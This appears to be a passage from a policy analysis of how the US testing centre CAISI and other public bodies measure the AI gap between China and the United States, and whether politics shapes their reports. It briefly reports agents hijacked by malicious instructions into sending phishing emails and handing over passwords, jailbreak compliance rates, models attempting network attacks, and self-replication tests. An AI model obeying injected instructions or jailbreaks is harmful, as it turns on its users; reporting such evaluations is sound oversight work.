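DeepSeek and CAISI mostly got similar results when they ran the same test. DeepSeek reported 90.1% on GPQA-Diamond, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*, and CAISI got 90%. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6% and CAISI got 74%. CAISI says its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its instructions, software tools and limits on computing. DeepSeek also published some unflattering results, including 57.9% on a test of factual questions where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6%.

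CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommended. For GLM-5.2, it also used a prompt that Z.ai had written for mathematics problems, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. Heres and colleagues recommended a similar approach to doses in drug trials. CAISI gave every model the same limits on computing, measured in tokens. This is a fair way to compare what the models can do with equal computing, but it doesn't account for the extra attempts that users of a cheaper model could afford.

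DeepSeek V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini across seven benchmarks. Its advantage depends partly on the task, because it costs less for the text it writes ($3.48 against $4.50 per million tokens) but more for new text it reads ($1.74 against $0.75). CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out money spent on failures. CAISI also excluded PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons. It listed DeepSeek's cost advantage among its main findings, though an assessor trying to flatter American companies could have omitted price altogether.

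### Safeguards and unreleased models

As in the Kimi K3 tests, CAISI measured ability for its GLM-5.2 report with the American models' system-level safeguards, the filters that run alongside a model and block dangerous requests, switched off. It left in place the refusals that developers had trained into both the American and Chinese models. The results may therefore understate what an attacker could do with a copy of GLM-5.2 whose trained refusals had been removed.

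The American models in that report included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, the test of flaws in Chrome's script engine, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Including it makes the American lead in ability look much larger. It doesn't change the time lag if that is measured from the release of the first American model to reach GLM-5.2's level, because that model came out before Mythos Preview.

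Models that nobody outside a company has seen are a bigger problem. If an American company had a model at GLM-5.2's level months before it released one, the true lag is longer than the release dates suggest. If Z.ai finished GLM-5.2 long before releasing it, the lag is shorter. An assessor that can question only its own country's companies could correct for their delays but not for those of foreign companies, and would therefore overstate its own country's position.

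### Two months closer, with similar scores

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall and Opus 4.6 at hacking, which implies a lag of about six months overall and just over four months at hacking. Z.ai had claimed that its model ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% CAISI had recorded for Opus 4.6.

According to CAISI's two reports, the Chinese frontier gained about two months on the American one between late April and mid-June, but readers can't tell from the published figures how much of that change came from the models and how much from changes to the benchmark suite. The new model, GLM-5.2, scored much like DeepSeek V4. On seven of the eight benchmarks for which CAISI lists both, they were within about two points of each other, and GLM-5.2 was seven points ahead on the eighth, CTF-Archive. CAISI's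 July table also drops ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had done badly, and adds ExploitBench, on which GLM-5.2 was well behind.

That is a reason to be cautious about any claim that the gap is growing or shrinking. When DeepSeek V4 came out, McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the gap might be widening, and the LessWrong post found that it had grown since January 2025. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed.

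### Competing estimates

CAISI arrived at the two-month figure for DeepSeek V4 by comparing DeepSeek's published scores with those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek estimated the gap at three to six months in its technical report, which the blogger Simon Willison quoted. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* added that the gap felt larger.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the top Chinese model was 2.7% behind the top American one, according to Caixin Global (2026), which described the two countries as near parity. This figure comes from a leaderboard, and readers can't convert it into months without knowing how fast the scores rise. A percentage can also mislead if the leaderboard uses chess-style ratings, as Arena does. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek's score of 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1,260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every score, the odds on every task would stay the same, but the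 gap would shrink to 20%.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, as CAISI does. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and counts back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, this lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Its index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so one point amounts to almost a month of progress.

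*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used the same index to compare open-weight models with closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, so this gap closely follows the national one. It averaged four months, or 8 points, from January to May 2026. But 8 points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take about seven months to rise that far. The same 8-point gap can therefore be reported as four, seven or more than eight months, depending on how an analyst converts points into time. This conversion may account for much of the apparent disagreement between Epoch's estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight.

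Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap between open and closed models from the length of the tasks they can finish, using data from the research group METR. Closed models could finish tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so open models lag by about 4.4 months. Open models have been doubling theirs every 3.9 months. At that pace, they would reach the closed models' current level in about three months, although the closed models would have improved by then.

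*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. On this index, China led the United States by about three months in open-weight models but trailed it overall.

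| Assessor and date | What it compared | Chinese or open-weight lag | Possible stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average | Research group with no model to sell |
| Stanford, April 2026 | Top models on a leaderboard | 2.7% | American university |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | V4 Pro and the frontier | 3–6 months (2 on CAISI's reading of its data) | Sells the model |
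| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months | US Commerce Department |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months | Research group with no model to sell |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months overall, 4 at hacking | US Commerce Department |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese models and closed models at hacking | 4–7 months | British government |
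| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Promotes open-source AI |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index | 3 months (2 at release) | Independent writer on AI |

### Interests or measures?

Assessors with different interests have sometimes reached similar estimates of the gap. DeepSeek gave a fairly small gap for its V4 model and the American government's CAISI gave a larger one, which fits their interests. But the LessWrong analysts, who work for neither side, got 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, which is as high as CAISI's figure. Mozilla has an interest in showing that open models are close behind, but its estimate of 4.4 months is slightly longer than Epoch's four.

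Estimates from a single organisation also vary about as much as estimates from different organisations. CAISI's range from four to eight months, depending on the model and the subject. Epoch's range from four months for open-weight models in general to the six or seven Barry found for hacking. An organisation's interests don't change that much in a few months, so most of this variation must come from the models, the tests and the conversion into months.

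Hacking is the best subject for comparing assessors because three of them measured it at around the same time. CAISI's match for GLM-5.2 implies a lag of just over four months, UK AISI found four to seven months, and Barry found six to seven for GLM-5.3, a later model from the same company. CAISI is part of the American government, and an office that wanted to boast would probably have reported a longer lag. But a short lag suits an office that wants money to deal with a threat, so even this comparison can't rule out bias.

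The published figures therefore support the view that differences between estimates of the gap come more from the measures used than from the assessors' interests, although the assessors choose the measures. A Chinese institute could test much of that concern by repeating CAISI's work, because seven of the nine benchmarks, DeepSeek's model weights and the scoring formula are public. If the institute weighted the domains equally and still found American models far ahead at hacking, suspicion of CAISI's motives would matter much less. If it chose different domain weights and found DeepSeek two months behind, readers could at least see which choice had changed the result.

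## Has the US government's AI testing centre become an advocate?

CAISI's estimates of how far China lags are close to those of analysts who work for neither government. But an office can measure accurately and still take a side, and CAISI's written duties include both measurement and advocacy. It tests models for national-security risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, and it assesses "the state of international AI competition". It also represents American interests abroad, where its job is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

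A finding that an American model is dangerous could help a foreign government justify that kind of regulation, so the centre is by design an advocate in one part of its work. There is little evidence that this role has distorted its measurements, but much more evidence that officials have controlled which results the public sees and that politicians have claimed more than the tests showed.

### From safety to "super intelligence"

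The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. From the start, it had purposes besides safety. The institute formed a taskforce with the Defense and Energy departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others to test models for national-security risks. The taskforce also aimed to strengthen American leadership in AI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

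The Trump administration seems to have considered a fairly mild change at first. In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely as they were. When Lutnick announced the change in June, the new name no longer included "safety". According to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), Lutnick said that people had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. These two tasks conflict, because an evaluator who is also responsible for improving an industry has a reason to find that it is doing well.

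Lutnick still wanted somebody to check models. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that shortly before the change he described a place where people could ask "Is this a safe model?" and promised that the government would not regulate the answer. The centre stayed inside NIST and became the AI industry's main point of contact with the government.

That role gives CAISI a second stake, unrelated to China, in staying on good terms with American companies. They let it test their models voluntarily, and a company that disliked a harsh public report could stop cooperating. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and said it had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier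 AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The leading Chinese models mostly have open weights, so CAISI can download them without permission. Even without political pressure, it would probably publish more about Chinese models than about American ones.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 added an instruction to study Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish the results. Most recently, in September 2026, President Trump officially renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The centre became CAISSI, and its web page now says "SI" where it used to say "AI". Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026).

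It is awkward for a measurement agency to describe what it measures with a term chosen by a politician, especially one that exaggerates. But the work under the new name looks familiar. NIST is accepting comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating "SI-Driven Uplift". Uplift means how much a model improves what people can do, including harmful things, and measuring it is ordinary risk assessment.

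### "American AI dominates"

CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and its lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks.

The models differed more on security. In one test, CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks and exposed them to malicious instructions meant to divert them. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model followed those instructions 12 times as often as agents running on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or handed over users' passwords, in a simulated environment. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the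 American models.

A tester would have trouble producing differences that large just by choosing convenient benchmarks. The choice of questions is easier to criticise. The White House had told CAISI to look for misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated them four times as often as the American models did. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, pointed out that the American models did not include xAI's Grok, which others had found to generate misinformation and hateful language. Grok might have done well on that test, but a broader test of political falsehoods with Grok included could have made the American side look worse.

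In the report, CAISI wrote that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task", and acknowledged that its measurements had known limitations. The press release was much less careful. In it, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

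CAISI had tested models from one Chinese company. It had no results for French or Canadian models, so its results could not support a warning about foreign AI in general. Lutnick also left out the finding least comfortable for American companies, that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

CAISI's scores may still be right, but the release blurs who was responsible for which claim. On NIST's page, Lutnick's conclusion comes in the second paragraph, between a short summary of the results and the detailed findings. He could have said the same thing in a separate statement without making it look like part of the evaluation.

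### What the Kimi K3 test found

The joint British and American test of July 2026 is better documented, because several people described the same results within a few weeks. The table gives Kimi K3's scores beside those of the strongest closed models. The American average on ExploitBench, the test of flaws in Chrome's script engine, comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

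| Measure | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Full exploits on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best models |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without a single full exploit because the test also counts partial progress. A model gets some credit for crashing the program, for example, and more for reading or changing memory it should not be able to reach. GLM-5.2 had scored 24%.

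The one complete network attack in ten attempts is harder to interpret because, if the attempts were independent, it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is a steadier measure, and Kimi K3 is clearly behind on it. But an attacker does not need to succeed consistently. If the true rate is 10%, someone who attacks ten equally weak networks has about a 65% chance of completing the attack on at least one. Real networks may be harder to attack, as the simulated one had no active defenders.

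UK AISI and CAISI disclosed most of what a critic would want to know. They wrote that they had run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so they gave that estimate a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

### Who said what about it

In their summary, the two institutes wrote that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the latest leading models on their hacking tests. Lutnick turned this into a claim about frontier AI in general.

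Six days before the institutes published their results, Sacks had cited the coding ranking to argue for light regulation. The results did little to support his case, because they showed a wide American lead in the area that most worried security officials. Within a week, Sacks had warned that America might lose the race and Lutnick had said that it was still ahead. These messages conflicted, so CAISI could not have tailored its findings to please both men.

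Other readers drew on different parts of the same page. Shen, writing in the *South China Morning Post*, presented the study as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open-weight models. Khanna, the House Democrat, did not mention the gap and quoted the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. All these readers started from results that the institutes had reported accurately.

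Britain's part in the test gives some protection against a slanted report, because the British government has no lead over China to promote and CAISI presumably could not rewrite a shared text alone. UK AISI also signed the summary, so American pressure is not the obvious explanation for why it began with the gap. UK AISI's own July study of open-weight models had a different emphasis, warning that defenders now had less time to prepare.

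CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is further evidence against capture. CAISI found that the model might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested (NIST, 2026), a finding of little use to an office looking for reasons to restrict Chinese AI. It added that people who run the model themselves can get round its safeguards. CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, which implies that no American company had released a better one. That judgement is weaker evidence against capture, because officials who want tighter export controls or a bigger testing budget can use a strong Chinese model as an argument.

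### Reports that came late or never

NIST was withholding AI research before CAISI existed. Participants in one of its exercises found 139 new ways to get round the safeguards of AI systems, including Meta's Llama, but the finished report was never published. According to The Decoder, sources told WIRED that officials had held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under Biden as well. The exercise tested safeguards and did not compare countries, so a ban on such comparisons would probably not have led to the report's publication.

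The next delay came in 2025, when the Commerce Department held back CAISI's DeepSeek-R1 results for months, as Remler described in Just Security. CAISI published an evaluation of R1 that September, but by then DeepSeek had released two newer models, which CAISI also tested. If the department had wanted propaganda, it would have published in January, when R1 had alarmed American investors and politicians and a report on its weaknesses would have been welcome. The delay fits Remler's explanation, indecision, better than it fits a plan to flatter American companies. It still did harm, because businesses were deciding whether to use R1 in those months.

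On 9 June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported the pause in CAISI's public reports and named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials behind it, according to Gizmodo. Officials were increasingly worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Asked about the story, a White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

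Under the executive order that agencies were carrying out during the pause, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are to build a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials thought this gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. The new group was not obviously better staffed, either. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration had cut CISA's workforce by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

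Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker. But that is a reason to publish the score without the method, and it does not explain a pause on all reports. Secrecy also lets officials reveal only the convenient results, and nobody outside can ask to see the rest.

One of the objections came from a Republican senator. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible. Budd praised CAISI for showing in public how leading Chinese models compared with American ones. His letter offers one argument against separating risk assessment from comparison. The comparisons expose CAISI to pressure, but they are also part of the reason a senator from the governing party defended its right to publish.

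The pause did not keep every report secret for long. CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, and NIST released a summary on 17 July. The Kimi K3 results followed six days later. Either the pause had ended by then or it did not apply to Chinese models. The second possibility would be more worrying, because publishing weaknesses in Chinese models while withholding those in American models would mislead the public, even if the tests were accurate.

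The documents that American companies publish with their models show a hint of that pattern. Transformer found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that UK AISI discovered and none that CAISI did. CAISI may have found little, told the companies privately, or tested on a smaller scale. Transformer also reports that in May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation.

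In an August letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Khanna wrote that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. He asked Lutnick to say by 1 September whether CAISI would test for censorship and propaganda in future. Remler says that CAISI had found closer alignment with the Communist Party in every new Chinese model. These findings had embarrassed China, and a centre that existed to promote American AI would hardly have dropped them. Whatever the reason, the case shows that someone can cut an assessor's output for motives that have little to do with making its own country look good.

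### Two directors in three months

CAISI's leadership was unstable during the same period. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the job of director after four days. Transformer attributes the decision to the White House, and partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Khanna's letter gives much the same account, citing a *Washington Post* story of 24 April. But according to Mitchell, the Commerce Department said Burns was still being onboarded when it decided to "move in a different direction" and chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science.

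The accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had really started. None mentions an unwelcome test result. If the reports about Anthropic are right, the pressure in this case came from a quarrel between the government and an American company, which someone worried only about national bias would miss. That pressure would have pushed CAISI towards harsh findings about the company's models.

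Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) quotes a Commerce official saying that the appointment had always been temporary. But the department's April statement, which Mitchell quotes, called Fall the next director and mentioned no time limit. Quartz (2026) reports that the department gave no reason for the departure and that Trump's spokesperson declined to comment. Khanna's letter describes both men as victims of the White House, but the public evidence for that is much weaker in Fall's case.

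CAISI published the Kimi K3 results three days after Fall resigned, while NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was filling in. The technical staff seem to have carried on, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who was the centre's head of AI safety. Their continued work is reassuring about the tests. But the next director will have seen how quickly someone can lose the job, and may avoid trouble without being asked to.

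### An adviser that decision-makers bypass

Transformer's reporting suggests that CAISI often lacked the influence that critics of capture usually assume a captured office has. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI had apparently tested the model only days before it went offline, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. But the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came from a struggle among cabinet members, White House staff, business leaders and Sacks.

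That weakens the charge that CAISI invented evidence to justify a policy, since officials acted without relying much on its evidence. It also makes the public comparisons look more important than they should. If officials seldom use CAISI's risk findings to make decisions, the most visible use of its work is Lutnick's, as proof that America is ahead.

The White House has since become more involved in running the centre. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) passed on a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move.

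Testers who work near decision-makers are more likely to be heard, and CAISI plainly needed to be. But Cairncross had helped to stop CAISI's public reports in June. According to Remler, Kratsios has publicly accused Moonshot of getting round limits on advanced chips and of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training its own model on Fable 5's answers. He may well be right, but he would still be supervising people whose work includes testing the models of a company he has publicly accused.

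### The Super Intelligence Force

Eight days before the Reuters story, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force that he called the Super Intelligence Force. It will coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World" in AI and to protect Americans' interests, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It will consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The other members that the Associated Press names, none of whom runs a testing body, are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office.

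For this subject, the choice of leader matters more than the membership. As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton oversees the agencies that estimate foreign threats, including how strong Chinese AI is and what China might do with it. He now also has the job of keeping America ahead. This gives him reasons both to play down China's progress and to play it up, because an estimate that China had caught up would suggest that his task force was failing, while an estimate that China was close behind would help him ask for money and authority.

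Sherman Kent wanted intelligence analysts to work at some distance from people with a policy to defend. Clayton's appointment removes that distance at the top, although the analysts below him can keep it. Career staff write most estimates, and agencies that disagree can record a dissent, as the armed services did when Stansfield Turner wrote much of an estimate himself in 1980. There is no public evidence that Clayton has changed any judgment about Chinese AI, but such evidence would take a long time to appear because his task force is two months old and most of the estimates he oversees are secret.

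In the meantime, it would help to make one small reform. The agencies could publish the range of their estimates of China's position, including any dissents, before the task force uses those estimates to justify asking for new powers. If Congress passes the House bill that calls for a formal estimate of Chinese AI, Clayton will be responsible for both that estimate and the campaign whose progress it measures.

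## How do other public bodies divide the work?

CAISI's written duties put testing, comparison and advocacy in one office. Other governments and international organisations have divided these jobs differently, but most have still published some kind of comparison. Two of the entries in the table summarise other people's research and involve no testing of their own. They are the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which scientists write for governments, and a scientific panel at the United Nations.

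| Body | Assesses risk? | Compares or ranks? | Who appoints and pays? | Names models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Yes | Models, but not countries | British government | Usually, but not in its 2025 overview |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Measures models against the most advanced ones | European Commission | Any fine would name the company |
| International network of institutes | Yes | No | Ten governments | Sometimes |
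| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes | Chinese and foreign models | Chinese state | Yes |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Yes | Gives countries' shares of models | Governments nominate advisers, and Britain hosts the staff | Runs no tests |
| UN scientific panel | Yes | Gives countries' shares of models and computing | General Assembly appoints, and governments and a private fund donate | Runs no tests |
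| GAO | No | Offers a method for ranking countries | US Congress pays | Runs no tests |

### Britain tests other countries' models

Britain set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023 to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Its remit does not include assessing how well Britain is doing. It gets £66 million a year, more than five times IFP's estimate of CAISI's budget, and has over 100 technical staff. AI companies let it test their models before release.

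For its first two years, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly with officials and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. The institute did not name the models or companies, and wrote that it did not intend to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

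Many of its charts show only the best score up to each date. The most advanced models completed about half of the apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, the success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These figures help estimate absolute risk, and no company or country can use them in its advertising.

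Leaving out the names also makes the results less useful. The testers compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break their safeguards against certain requests. A bank choosing between the two would want to know which was harder to break. The institute did compare groups of models, however, by including an estimate, based on outside data, that openly available models trailed closed ones by four to eight months.

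By July 2026 AISI was naming the models it tested. In its study of open-weight models' hacking skills, both open-weight models were Chinese and all the closed models were American, but AISI mentioned neither country. It presented the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare. It gave prices too, because an attacker may still choose a weaker model if it is cheap. One long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with comparable American models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Any journalist can turn these results into a national ranking, but a minister would find little in the study to quote as a national victory.

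Remler complained in Just Security that the institute had published evaluations only of American systems until 2026, but the July study also drew on internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The institute had therefore been testing competitors of the leading American models, very likely including Chinese ones, without publishing the results. This may have misled readers about as much as not testing these models would have, because the only named models readers could connect with weaknesses were American.

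### What Britain wants from AI

Britain's nearest equivalent to a domestic frontier developer is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. The AI Security Institute therefore faces little pressure to say that British developers are ahead. The British government does want investment and cooperation from American companies, though. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reports that when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in 2025, he also announced a partnership with Anthropic. He said the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". The institute has since signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind.

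A government courting these companies has a reason not to embarrass them, and the institute, like CAISI, needs their permission to test unreleased models. There is little sign that these pressures have softened its findings. It reported finding weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, and it has since published alarming results about named OpenAI models.

Britain also competes on the quality of its AI testing. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists highlighting the institute's "world-leading technical work" as one reason for publishing the overview. An institute that becomes famous for finding dangerous abilities has some reason to keep finding them, which is a different bias from the one people worry about in CAISI.

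Kyle did not require the institute to run the kind of political test that CAISI had to run on Chinese models. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, he said that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias.

In July 2026 the prime minister moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the public sector to use AI. A new AI Taskforce will pursue AI's opportunities for growth, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was already the prime minister's AI adviser before the move. As with the CAISSI officials bound for the White House, being closer to decision-makers has a drawback, because the testers now work beside colleagues whose success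 depends on people adopting AI. The institute's mission has not changed, and there seems to be no published study of whether the move has affected its work.

### Europe can fine the companies it assesses

Under the European Union's AI Act, an assessment can lead to a penalty. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

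The law's strictest duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines by comparison, as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model could therefore fall out of this group as others improve, without becoming any less dangerous. The law also presumes that a model belongs in the group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, a threshold that doesn't depend on anyone else's progress. The developer's nationality doesn't matter under either test.

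Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and GAO notes that the EU, like China, has said it aims to become a global leader in AI. A foreign company fined by the European Commission can therefore accuse it of holding back a competitor.

The AI Act provides some protection against this. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's highest court, where the Commission would have to defend its reasoning. A panel of scientists can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. Its members must be independent of AI developers and publicly declare their interests. Unlike the British institute, the AI Office can demand access, but companies have more reason to dispute its tests and to share only what they must. The powers are only four months old, so it is too early to say whether this trade-off is worthwhile.

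### Joint tests without a winner

Japan, Singapore and South Korea have testing institutes too. They belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which ten governments share their methods. In the network's first joint exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models to see whether their results would match.

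Singapore's institute later led a larger exercise on two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Swahili. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, and both people and an AI model judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. The UN's scientific panel similarly reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data.

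Testing how a model behaves in different languages is a good use of national institutes, since each one can supply speakers of languages that the others lack. The tests did not compare countries, so none could come first. But the results are little help to someone who needs to know how soon an open-weight model will match the best closed ones.

Remler wants close partners within the network to regularly assess new models together, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. He argues that Beijing would then find it harder to dismiss any restrictions as American protectionism. But China doesn't belong to the network, and Remler also suggests working with Taiwan, which is unlikely to make the results more persuasive in Beijing.

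### Chinese testers compare models too

China's counterpart to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and research organisations that started in early 2025. It promotes AI development as well as safety. One participant, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a risk analysis of recent models in July 2025. The analysis used a framework that the laboratory had written with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

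The laboratory tested Chinese and American models side by side and identified them by name. For each type of risk, it placed models in a green, yellow or red zone, and it put none in the red. Concordia AI also runs a public monitoring service that covers models from China, the United States and Europe. Both projects compare Chinese and foreign models to sort them by danger, not to decide which country leads.

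Unlike a ranking, the zones don't let a tester improve a model's result by choosing weaker rivals, because a model's colour depends on whether it crosses a set line. Pressure could still affect where that line is drawn. The laboratory also develops its own models, which gives it a commercial or professional stake as well as a national one. Outsiders can repeat some of its tests on open-weight models, but they cannot tell whether it has withheld results that would embarrass Chinese companies.

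### Scientists from many countries

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the AI summit that Britain hosted in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 governments and several international organisations nominate its advisers. Independent experts write the report and do not recommend policies. In their November 2025 update, they estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The first full edition, published in January 2025, compared countries a little more directly, noting that most of 2023's notable general-purpose models were American. It treated this mainly as a source of inequality between countries.

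The UN created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. More than 2,600 people applied, and the General Assembly appointed 40 of them in February 2026, for terms of three years according to Minkara. The United Nations' *FAQ* sets out the panel's rules:

- No more than two members can have the same nationality.
- Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any interests that could create a conflict.
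- They study only non-military uses of AI and do not prescribe policy.
- The UN does not review or approve their findings.

The limit on nationalities stops any country from dominating the panel, but it doesn't restrict who employs the members, so an Italian or French member could work for an American AI company.

The panel could still say who leads under these rules. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) counts 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from everywhere else. It puts 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China. The United States thus has about 1.7 times as many notable models as China and five times as much of this computing power.

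But the panel is more concerned with the gap between the two leaders and everyone else than with the contest between those two. Its members come from 37 countries, most of which depend on models they cannot build or inspect. Including people from many countries changes which comparison seems important, but it doesn't remove the interest in comparing.

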